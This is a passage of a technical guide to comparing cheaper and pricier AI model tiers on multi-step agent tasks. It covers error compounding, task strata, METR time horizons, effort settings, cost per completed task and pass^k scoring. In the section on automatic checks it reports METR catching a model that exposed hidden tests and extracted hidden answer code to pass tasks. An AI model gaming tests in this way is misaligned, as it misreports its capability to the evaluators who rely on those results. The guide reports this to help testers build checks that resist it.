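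The factor of four is also rough, because the short tasks take a person up to five minutes and the long ones take between 30 minutes and two hours. Human time is a poor predictor of the number of steps anyway. Khanal and colleagues found that document work taking a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software work of the same length needs 15 to 25.

They attribute the faster fall to correlated errors, since a confused agent tends to stay confused, but correlation alone would slow the fall. Suppose a model makes one mistake per hundred steps on average. If the mistakes are independent, about 37% of hundred-step runs contain none. If they come in bursts of five, a burst occurs once per 500 steps on average, and about 82% of runs contain no mistakes. For success to fall faster than pⁿ, the steps must get harder as tasks get longer, or agents must repair fewer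 of their mistakes.

### Does the failure rate change during a task?

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that the failure rate stays constant during a task. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve that lets the rate rise or fall, and the best fit had a falling rate for every AI model. A falling rate means more success on tasks longer than the half-life, and less on shorter ones, than Ord's original constant-rate model predicts.

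The change matters most to buyers who need high reliability. Under a constant failure rate, an agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of almost nine minutes 99% of the time. With the falling rate that Ord describes as typical, that length shrinks to about half a minute. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the falling-rate curve and gives a 99% length about twenty times as long. Ord calls the lengths for 99% success "deeply uncertain", and a buyer shouldn't rely on any figure extrapolated from a 50% success rate.

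The average failure rate could also fall with task length even if the rate within each task is constant. Suppose half of the tasks in a test are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours. The agent would complete about 55% of one-hour tasks. A single constant rate would then predict 9% for four-hour tasks, but the agent would complete 25%, nearly all of them easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

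Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that, in general, the success curves taken as evidence of a falling failure rate are equally compatible with a constant or rising rate within each task, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. Repeated runs can help separate these explanations because they show whether an agent keeps failing at the same tasks.

When Zhao applied this idea to METR's repeated runs, he found no evidence of a falling rate and some evidence of a rising one in the strongest models. The second result was fragile, because it disappeared in the newer of METR's two data releases when he kept only tasks that people had been timed on. It also holds only if the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps would be on their own.

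Zhao tested that requirement and found that it can fail. He gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched on, chains of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. The model got all 24 steps of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs, but it got the same 24 steps right in only 573 runs when they were the first half of a 48-step task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b lost even more accuracy on the first 48 steps when the task was 96 steps long. Much of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the request, although for Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens.

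This finding comes from two fairly small models on one artificial kind of task, and neither was working as an agent. But it undermines the assumption that a model has a single accuracy per step, which a tester can measure on short tasks and raise to the power n to predict success over n steps. A tester who wants to compare two tiers on hundred-step jobs has to run jobs of about that length.

Zhao's experiment also suggests a way to make long jobs safer. When he gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct result of step 24, its error rate fell to about the level of a short task. The hotel could try this by having someone confirm the amount due before a fresh agent changes the booking and charges the card. The gain depends on that check, because a fresh agent given the wrong amount will charge it.

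## Building a task set that separates simple from complex work

A test can show where the gap between two tiers opens only if its tasks come in several known degrees of complexity. Testers therefore divide the tasks into strata. A stratum is a group of tasks of similar complexity, with a score of its own, so a large number of easy questions can't hide failures on long jobs. The work goes in this order:

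1. Pick one line of work, such as changes to hotel bookings.
2. Choose one measure of complexity, and keep everything else about the tasks as steady as possible.
3. Do each task by hand, write down the correct final result, and assign the task to a stratum.
4. Write a program that checks the final result.
5. Try the whole arrangement on a few spare tasks, repair what doesn't work, and then close the list.
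6. Run the two models.

The models come last because a tester who has already seen their results can easily find reasons to call the failed tasks hard.

### Choosing the measure

There are at least five reasonable candidates, and they can rank the same tasks differently.

| Measure | Value for the booking change | Advantage | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent actions | Seven | Each action is another chance to spoil the result | Some actions are much harder than others |
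| Human completion time | Perhaps five minutes | It allows comparison of very different jobs | Work that is slow for a person is quick for an agent |
| Files or systems involved | Three: bookings, room search, card payments | Anyone can count them | A job needs forty actions in a single system |
| Length of the policy | A few sentences | The tester can change it without changing the request | Only one rule in a long policy matters |
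| Ambiguity of the request | Low, since the guest names her dates | Real requests are often vague | People disagree about the correct result |

For multi-step tasks, the number of dependent actions is usually the best measure of complexity, because it is the n in pⁿ. The tester should count the actions in a correct solution, not those an agent took, since a confused agent may make thirty tool calls to answer a simple question. The count also depends on the harness, since a tool that returns both the booking and the price of the new dates combines two actions into one. The tools therefore have to be final before the tester counts.

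Ambiguity is the hardest to use. If a guest writes on a Thursday that she wants to come "next weekend", two staff members may take that to mean different dates, which leaves a program no single correct result to check against. To find such requests, the tester can have two people write down the correct result separately. The tester can then reword the requests they disagree on, or make a clarifying question the correct result.

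However complexity is measured, the subject should stay the same from the simplest tasks to the most complex. If the simple tasks were about breakfast times and the complex ones about tax on business travel, a gap on the complex tasks might only show that the pro model knows more about tax. In *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, McMillan (2026) avoided this by testing database queries on the same subject matter at five levels of complexity. McMillan fixed the levels in advance, according to the number of tables and the query features needed, and used an automatic check.

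A hotel that worries more about its policy than about long tasks could build a second set that keeps the same seven-step change but lengthens the policy from one page to five and then to twenty. If one set varied both the policy and the number of steps, the hotel couldn't tell which caused the failures.

### A ladder of booking tasks

The tasks in the ladder below differ mainly in the number of linked stays. The policy, the tools and the style of the guest's message stay the same. In the third and fourth strata, the guest is on a cycling tour with bookings at several of the chain's hotels. She gives a new arrival date only for the first stay, and each later stay must begin on the day the previous one ends.

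| Stratum | Request | Actions in a correct solution | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Say whether a booking can be moved | 3 | The answer matches the booking type |
| 2 | Move one stay | 7 | Right dates, one charge of the right amount, agreement before any change |
| 3 | Move three linked stays | 17 | The same for all three, with a single charge for the total |
| 4 | Move eight linked stays | 42 | The same for all eight |

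Tasks in the first stratum take three actions: find the booking, check its type and reply. Tasks in the others take five actions per stay (steps 1 to 4 and step 6), plus two that happen once per task, quoting the total and charging the card. For the hypothetical models that get 99% and 99.5% of steps right, the expected gaps are about 1.5, 3, 7.5 and 15 percentage points, from the first stratum to the last.

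Without the links, the fourth stratum would just be the second-stratum task done eight times. METR likewise doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task.

The strata differ in more than one way. Tasks with eight stays also have more text and a longer sum, and the first stratum ends in an answer while the others end in a changed record. Comparing the upper three strata is therefore most informative. The extra text matters little to a buyer, because real long jobs have it too.

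Some requests belong in a lower stratum than they seem to. A guest's request to move a prepaid booking looks much like those in the second stratum, but the agent only has to find the booking, see that it is prepaid and refuse. The task takes three actions, so it belongs in the first stratum. Its check must look for the refusal as well as the database state, because an agent that did nothing would also leave the database correct.

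The checks should read the booking and payment records instead of the agent's report, and the agent should have no access to the checks. METR (2026) encountered this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In one task the model put code in its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness, and the final measurement depended heavily on how it treated the runs with cheating. A tester should read a sample of the successful runs as well as the failed ones.

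### METR's time horizon

The best-known use of human time as a measure of complexity is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For the rest, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. An agent then attempts each task six times.

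METR next fits a logistic curve, which, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. It can be written as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

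*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two points imply that b is about 0.81, which gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task on the curve. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

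The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the odds on individual tasks can be very different. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

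METR published its latest figures in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new task set are estimates.

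A buyer can't assume these lengths hold for other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that AI abilities vary greatly between types of task. Faisal reports that OpenAI's models did worse on the real tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original ones. He also reports a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam, who put the 80% horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam's figures are one person's adjustment of company data, but even a tenth of that error would ruin a staffing plan.

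The human times themselves are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons and found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time barely changed, so the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon. A hotel that timed a single receptionist would have much weaker data than METR.

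Equal increases in the time a task takes people may not make it equally harder for an agent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 METR tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30, then climbed steadily. It therefore rose much less from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On tasks like these, a three-minute stratum and a 25-minute one would be nearly equal in difficulty for the models.

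### Human time in three kinds of work

*Beyond pass@1*, by Khanal and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence against relying on human time alone. Its 396 tasks cover software, web research and document processing in four bands of estimated human time, with 33 tasks for each combination of band and type of work. Ten models were each to attempt every task three times in each of two harnesses, and 23,392 of the 23,760 planned runs were completed.

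The researchers counted complete successes and also gave partial credit. They divided each task into three to six parts, with weights that added up to 1. In one software task, the agent had to repair a program that sent too many queries to its database. Finding the cause earned 0.25, reducing the queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the supplied tests 0.20. An agent that managed only the first two scored 0.60, but the task still counted as a failure.

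These are the average partial-credit scores for all ten models in the simpler harness:

| Type of work | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 120 min or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Tasks that take people longer were much harder for the models in software, but human time made almost no difference in document processing. The number of tool calls probably explains much of this, since document jobs need far fewer than software jobs that take a person equally long. A test that mixed the three types of work and sorted tasks by human time would put jobs of very different difficulty in the same stratum.

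Some of the fall in software scores may come from the harness, which limited each reply to 2,048 tokens and each run to 120,000 tokens of input. Those limits could lower an agent's scores more on tasks that require rewriting long files than on tasks that require extracting a few figures. The human times are also rough estimates, because the researchers checked them against their own working times on only a sample of tasks.

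Which model looks better can depend on the type of work. On tasks of 30 minutes or more, GLM-4.5 Air completed 77.3% of the software jobs and Llama 3.3 70B only 12.1%. In web research, Llama led with 68.2% to GLM's 50.0%. A buyer who saw only the overall averages, 72.7% for GLM and 44.6% for Llama, would choose GLM for research, where it would probably do worse.

The second harness let the agent keep notes, which it saw again on every turn. On the two longer bands the notes never helped, and they lowered the partial-credit score of Kimi K2.5 by 0.14. The researchers also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent's tool calls become disorganised. DeepSeek V3 had the most, in 19% of runs in the longest band, although it was among the best models there. The researchers suggest that strong models try more ambitious plans. But the detector measures the variety of tools in a short stretch of calls,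 so it may partly be flagging agents that use several tools well.

In the study's trial run, some models on free accounts reached their daily limit after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated their overall success rates by up to 15%. Mixing the strata in the running order would prevent this. The trial also had only 19 tasks, and its software scores across the four bands were 0.97, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.68. The rise in the last band disappeared in the full study, so one or two tasks per stratum are far too few.

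Partial credit helps when almost no run succeeds completely, because it distinguishes an agent that nearly finishes from one that fails immediately. It is less suitable for the hotel, where an agent that moves seven of eight linked stays might earn 0.9 but leave the cyclist with nowhere to sleep one night. Complete success should remain the main score, with partial credit used to find where failures begin.

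### Difficulty that depends on the models' answers

Tasks can also be sorted by which models solve them, without counting steps. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) did this in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* with three Claude 4.5 models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. A problem was easy if all three solved it, medium if only Haiku failed, hard if only Opus succeeded, and very hard if all three failed.

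This was reasonable because they wanted to know how many of its wrong answers Haiku could correct after asking Opus ten yes-or-no questions, so they needed problems on which Haiku was wrong "by construction". The same labels would be useless for measuring the gap between tiers, because they guarantee the scores regardless of how large the real difference is. Haiku and Opus both score 100% on the easy problems, and on the medium and hard ones Haiku scores 0% and Opus 100%.

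Chance can also inflate the gap when a tester labels problems "hard" because one model failed them and the other solved them. Suppose two identical models each solve every problem half the time. If each model tries every problem once, the first will fail and the second succeed on about a quarter of them. The tester will measure a 100-point gap on that quarter, and the gap will disappear when she runs the models again.

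Rinberg and colleagues' results suggest that many of their labels did not mark the limit of Haiku's ability. When Haiku asked and answered its own questions, without help from Opus, it corrected 19% of its medium and hard failures on a set of school maths problems and 36% on a set of short programming tasks. Both luck and the extra time Haiku had to think could explain these corrections.

The same error can also be harder to notice. A manager might fill the complex stratum with requests she remembers the flash model getting wrong last month. These are real requests, but she has selected them for the flash model's failures and not for the pro model's. She could instead draw a random sample from all of last month's requests and count the actions in each.

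### Scorers that reward length

Sorting tasks well by difficulty doesn't help if the scorer measures the wrong thing. In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) gave four models 263 written tasks at three levels of difficulty. A program scored each response out of ten, with up to three points for completeness, three for depth, two for the quality of reasoning and two as a bonus adjusted for difficulty. On a scale of 100, the average score was 53.2 for easy tasks, 59.0 for medium ones and 61.0 for hard ones, and all four models scored higher on harder tasks.

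Jadhav and Danve acknowledge that the rise in scores from easy to hard tasks is an artifact. Hard tasks drew longer and more structured responses, and the scoring program gave those more points. The bonus may also have contributed, since it was worth up to 20 points on the final scale and the whole rise was less than eight. None of the four parts of the score directly measures whether the answer is right.

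Such a scorer could also hide a difference between tiers. The four models finished within 3.6 points of one another, which the paper takes to mean that performance depends more on the skill than on the model. The narrow spread might equally mean that all four write long, well-organised answers. At the hotel, an agent that charged €60 and sent a warm five-paragraph message could outscore one that charged the correct €100 and confirmed it in one line.

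Before running any model, testers can check whether the scorer favors long answers over correct ones. They can write a short correct answer and a long wrong one for a few tasks in each stratum, and fix the scorer if the wrong answer ever scores higher.

### Strata that are too easy or too hard

A stratum can't show which model is better if every model scores close to 100% on it (a ceiling effect) or close to 0% (a floor effect). In Khanal and colleagues' shortest band, GLM-4.5 Air completed 94.9% of tasks and DeepSeek V3 92.9%, a difference too small to rank them, but in the longest band they completed 66.7% and 79.8%. Llama 3.1 8B completed 2% of the tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, so an even weaker model could hardly have scored any lower.

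A success rate p near 0% or 100% leaves results little room to vary, which can also create a misleading pattern. Khanal and colleagues divided the variance of each model's results on the two longer bands by the variance on the two shorter ones. The ratio was about 2.5 for the strongest models and well below 1 for the weakest, and they advise buyers to prefer models with a high ratio. But the formula p(1 − p), applied to the average success rates alone, gives ratios of 2.4 for MiniMax M2.5 and 0.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, close to the measured values of 2.6 and 0.26. The ratio therefore adds very little to the averages, and it would fall if a strong model became nearly perfect on long tasks.

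METR has also had trouble keeping its task set hard enough. Its method needs both tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it can't, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31. Soon afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. Cotra (2026) gives the model's 50% time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable.

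The tester can fix this by adding strata during the trial on spare tasks. If both tiers move eight linked stays almost without error, she can add a stratum of twenty stays, which takes 102 actions. If both nearly always fail at eight, she can add a stratum of five stays between the third and the fourth. She is still sorting tasks by the number of actions, so this doesn't bring back the circular definition, as long as she writes new tasks for the real test and doesn't pick the ones that separated the models in the trial.

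An easy stratum should stay in the set even when both tiers score 98% or 99% on it. If most of the hotel's messages are of that kind, these scores are the best evidence that the flash model can handle them. They do little to show which model is better, and confirming a one-point difference would take a very large number of tasks.

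## Making the comparison between tiers fair

Once the tasks and checks are ready, the tester must choose which versions of the two models to run, how much reasoning to allow, what instructions and limits to set, and how to count the cost. Any of these choices can create a gap between two tiers or hide one. Many examples below come from Artificial Analysis, which tests models from all the large providers. Its Intelligence Index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score.

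### Model generation

A new flash model can match or beat an older pro model. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57, about five points below GPT-6.2 Astra but level with GPT-6 Astra, which came out less than three months earlier. A tester would therefore find a gap of about five points or none, depending on which version of Astra she used. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which uses an earlier version of the index, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 11 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini 3.7 Flash has matched that Pro model at writing secure code.

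One generation can make a large difference to a model's score on a single test. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), Sonnet 5 scored 10.3% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6% at the same token price. A newer model can also score lower, as GPT-6.2 Sol did on Artificial Analysis' index for coding agents. It scored three points below GPT-6.1 Sol, mainly because it left more key facts out of its answers in one of the index's tests.

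Comparing models of the same generation shows what a customer gains by choosing the larger one. Comparing a new flash model with an old pro model is just as fair if the customer already uses the old one and wants to know whether she can switch to something cheaper. She can answer both questions by running the new flash, the new pro and the old pro.

Even an exact version number may not identify the model that did the work, because some providers' safeguards pass certain requests to a different "fallback" model. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, but Fable's results excluded nine tasks that had used a fallback model. A buyer should probably include such tasks, since her own requests could also go to a fallback model,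 and report how many there were.

### Reasoning effort

Many current models have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before replying. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in October that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at max, while Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 36 at max. Opus leads by 22 points when both models run at max, but Haiku at max is one point ahead of Opus at low.

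Running both models at the same named setting doesn't solve the problem, because each provider decides what its labels mean. Even within Google's lineup, the top setting is "high" for Gemini 4 Carbon but "xhigh" for the cheaper Gemini 4 Neon. In Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the two models score the same when both run at high, and Neon costs less than half as much per task. When each runs at its top setting, Neon scores one point higher and costs only 17% less.

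More effort can also lower a score. On a test of questions about long PDF documents, Neon scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at xhigh. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol scores three points higher on coding at xhigh than at max. A tester who sets both tiers to their highest effort may therefore lower one tier's score.

Ekekezie (September 2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, avoided relying on labels. The study uses a chain in which one model drafts a text, a second criticises it and a third makes the final revision. Ekekezie tested only the third model's judgement of whether the critic was right, and used fixed text for the rest. In one case, a patient's dose has already gone from 15 mg to 20 mg, and the draft proposes 25 mg, with a return to the previous dose if there are side effects. The previous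 dose would then be 20 mg, but a field on the patient's form gives the "previous dose" as 15 mg, and a critic may call for that figure.

The study tested a smaller and a larger model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 21 combinations of model and reasoning effort, with 600 judgements per combination. The score was the average of a model's accuracy when the critic was right and its accuracy when the critic was wrong, so a model that always agreed with the critic would score 0.5. GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 with reasoning off and 0.942 at its highest setting.

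Ekekezie compared every setting of the larger model with every measured setting of the smaller one, and asked two questions about each provider:

- Does every setting of the larger model beat at least the smaller model's worst setting?
- Does at least one setting of the larger model beat all of the smaller model's settings?

The answer to both questions was yes for Google and Anthropic. For OpenAI, the data did not support a yes to either. GPT-5.2 with reasoning off did worse than GPT-5-mini at its worst setting, and no GPT-5.2 setting clearly beat every GPT-5-mini setting.

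This design can reveal useful comparisons that matching by label would miss. Gemini 3 Pro at low effort scored 0.965 for $0.0030 per judgement, and Gemini 3 Flash at medium effort scored 0.894 for $0.0022. A buyer would want to compare those two, although their labels differ. The results are weak evidence about long jobs, because the study has only ten underlying cases and each needs a single judgement. Claude Opus 4.6, the larger Anthropic model, also helped write the cases, which may have raised its score.

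A hotel could try each tier at three or four settings on tasks that aren't in the real test, then use the best setting for each tier in the real test. Choosing settings based on the real test's results would inflate both scores, because the best of several results is partly luck. The model tried at more settings would usually gain more.

### Harness and prompt

In *It's Not the Capability* (May 2026), Cho tested how much the instructions around a task affect the score. Cho uses "harness" to mean only these instructions, which is narrower than the usual sense. The study has 24 small tasks, such as editing a file, fixing a bug or returning facts in a fixed format. Every prompt contained all twelve files the model might need, and a program marked each result as a pass or a failure.

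The light version had two lines, with a role for the model and the task. The "balanced" version added a four-step procedure and a list of the files the model could use. The strict version had six stages, criteria for success and instructions for checking the work. Six models did each task once in each version, which makes 432 runs. These are the success rates of the three largest:

| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
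|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, thinking on | 87.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.8% | 95.8% | 87.5% |

Gemini beats Qwen by eight points with the light instructions but loses by 25 with the strict ones. A tester who tried only one set of instructions could have reported either model as better, depending on the set.

All 18 of Gemini's failures with the two longer versions were replies in the wrong format. It still passed every file-editing and repair task. Cho suspects that the long instructions led it to explain its work when it should have given only the answer. If so, a harness that extracted the answer from the surrounding text might have prevented much of the drop. These failures should count if the buyer's own software would reject such replies, but not otherwise.

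Each score is based on only 24 tasks. Gemini's fall from 95.8% to 58.3% is a drop from 23 tasks to 14, and the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 79% to 100% and 37% to 78%. That drop is probably too large to be chance. But Qwen's scores are 21, 18 and 22 tasks, so its apparent advantage with strict instructions could easily be chance. The study also doesn't include a flash and a pro model from the same provider.

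A daily token limit set by GPT-OSS's host also nearly spoiled the comparison. The model reached it halfway through the strict tasks and returned nothing for the remaining twelve, but Cho noticed and reran them.

Artificial Analysis runs coding tasks for the Intelligence Index in its own harness, Stirrup, but its index for coding agents pairs models with their providers' harnesses. A common harness makes it easier to attribute a difference to the models, although it may suit one of them better. Separate harnesses show what customers would get, but a lead could come from the model or the harness. If both tiers come from one provider, the tester can usually avoid this choice by running them in that provider's harness.

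The prompt can also make the comparison unfair. If the hotel has spent six months refining its instructions for the pro model, the flash model starts at a disadvantage. The tester can run both models with the original prompt, then spend equal time adjusting the instructions for each on tasks that aren't in the test, and run both again. If the gap shrinks, part of it came from the prompt.

### Time and token limits

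The same limit can still favour one model over the other. On the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis found that Neon took about 21 minutes per task and Carbon about 36, but Neon wrote about 15% more tokens. A 30-minute limit would probably cut off more of Carbon's runs, while a tight limit on output tokens would hurt Neon more.

Generous limits on time and length are better for finding out what a model can do. For a purchase, the limits should match the real service, since few hotel guests will wait 36 minutes for a reply. The tester should record how many of each tier's runs stopped at a limit and rerun a few with the limit doubled. If those runs then succeed, the gap between tiers was partly due to speed or length, and the buyer can decide whether to pay for the extra time.

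### Equal attempts, money or time

Giving each tier the same number of attempts shows how often a customer would get a correct result from one request. But it ignores price, and a cheaper model could make more attempts or do more reasoning for the same money. In Artificial Analysis' October figures, with both models at max effort, Opus 5.5 scores 58 at $10.04 per task and GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 at $1.27. At low effort, Opus costs $0.98 per task, much closer to Sol's price at max, but its score falls to 35. These models come from different companies, but the lead could change in the same way between two tiers from one provider.

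Extra attempts help only if a person or an automated check can pick out a correct one. Sinha and colleagues, for example, gained little by taking the majority answer from several attempts by a smaller model. Each attempt at a booking change would also need its own copy of the database, because ten attempts on the real one could charge the guest ten times.

Giving both tiers equal time makes most sense when a person is waiting for the result. A fast flash model might finish, check its work and try again before the pro model finishes once. But elapsed time also depends on how busy the provider's servers are, so the tester should run both tiers at the same times of day.

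For most buyers, the main comparison should give each tier the same number of attempts, with cost and time reported beside the success rates. Readers who care more about money or speed can then compare the tiers on those.

### Cost per completed task

Token price is a poor guide to the cost of a job because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. The table gives October and November figures from Artificial Analysis for the average cost of one task in the Intelligence Index. The Carbon figures come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and use the model's full price.

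| Model and effort | Dollars per million tokens, in / out | Dollars per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, max | 1 / 5 | 0.96 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 2 / 10 | 1.27 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 10 / 50 | 6.24 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, xhigh | 3 / 15 | 6.44 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 4 / 20 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 4 / 20 | 10.04 |

A model with cheaper tokens can cost more per task. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost two and a half times as much as Opus's, but Astra cost 38% less per task. Carbon and Opus have the same token prices, but Opus generated 173,000 tokens per task and Carbon 123,000. Terra's tokens cost half as much as Sol's, but it cost three quarters as much per task. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that even a flash model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cost 75% more to run on the index than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

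Listed input prices can be misleading too. An agent resends much of the same text to the model on every turn, and providers charge less for text they have recently processed (cached input). Neon's input price is $3 per million tokens, or $0.15 when cached. The same model can therefore cost far more in a harness that makes poor use of the cache.

These figures still include tasks the model fails, because the measure Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in June is total cost divided by the number of all tasks. To get the cost per completed task, a buyer divides the total cost by the number of successes, or the cost per attempt by the success rate.

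Suppose the hotel tests two models on moving eight linked stays. For simplicity, each model has one price for all tokens.

| | Flash model | Pro model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $5 | $20 |
| Tokens per attempt | 80,000 | 30,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.40 | $0.60 |
| Attempts that succeed | 50% | 90% |
| Cost per completed task | $0.80 | $0.67 |

The flash model's tokens cost a quarter as much as the larger model's, but each completed task costs 20% more. If a member of staff also checks every attempt, at $2 each, a completed task costs $4.80 with the flash model and $2.89 with the larger one. The hotel should do this calculation separately for each stratum, because the flash model could easily be cheaper on simple questions.

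The $0.80 is only an average, because more attempts won't help with any task that the flash model always fails.

The same arithmetic gives a break-even point for real models. Neon costs $6.44 per attempt and Carbon costs $7.76, so Neon is cheaper per completed task if its success rate is more than 83% of Carbon's. If Carbon completes 60% of a company's tasks, Neon breaks even at about 50%. The company needs its own success rates for this comparison, and preferably its own costs, because the index score is a weighted mix of different measures, not the share of tasks a model completes.

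Costs from one set of tasks don't transfer well to another. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists a cost of $1.67 per task for that model on an early version of the index. At the same standard token prices, the cost was $3.26 on a later version and $6.24 on the one released in October.

### What a report should state

Scores on an index can change even when the model's name doesn't. Carbon scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' index for coding agents in October and 55 in November. A reader can make sense of such a change only if the report describes the test in detail. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* is a useful example, because it lists the number of tasks, runs per task, scoring method and weight for every test in the Intelligence Index. To make a comparison of two tiers repeatable, a report should state:

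- the exact version of each model, the dates of the runs, and any use of a fallback model
- the effort setting for each model, and how the tester chose it
- the harness and its version, with the full prompt and list of tools
- the limits on time, tokens and actions, and how many runs reached them
- the number of tasks in each stratum, the number of runs per task, and the scoring rule
- any runs that the tester excluded or repeated, and why
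- the tokens used, including cached input, and the prices and discounts on the day

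## Scoring repeated attempts

Once the models, tools and limits are fixed, a tester can run each task several times, restoring the database before every run. Each task then has a count, such as three successes in five attempts. There are three common ways to turn the counts into a score:

- **pass@1** is the average share of single attempts that succeed.
- **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds.
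- **pass^k** is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed.

Pass@k comes from research on program writing, where automatic tests can often pick out a good program from several attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. Customer service needs a different score because a hotel can't make several attempts at charging a guest and keep only the correct one.

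### Calculating the scores

For one task with c successes in n runs, the formulas are:

pass@1 = c ÷ n

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The third formula gives the fraction of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The tester scores each task, then averages the scores within each stratum. These estimators are unbiased, meaning that if the tester repeated the whole test many times, the results would average out to the true value.

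*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) gives the example of three successes in five runs. Pass@1 is 60%. There are ten possible groups of three runs, and only one contains all three successes, so pass^3 is 10%. Every group contains at least one success because only two runs failed, so pass@3 is 100%.

An estimate for a single task is very rough. With five runs, the pass^3 estimate can only be 0%, 10%, 40% or 100%. If the model's true chance of success on the task is 60%, its true pass^3 is 21.6% and its true pass@3 is 93.6%. The estimates become useful only when averaged over many tasks.

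Hamdi and colleagues used these scores on 17 programming tasks from finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. When Claude Opus 5 had to answer in one go, its pass@3 was 90.6% and its pass^3 was 65.9%. When it could run and revise its code before submitting it, the scores rose to 96.5% and 77.1%. Even then, the model would solve nearly all the tasks at least once in three attempts but fail at least once on almost a quarter of them.

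### Why pass@1 is not enough

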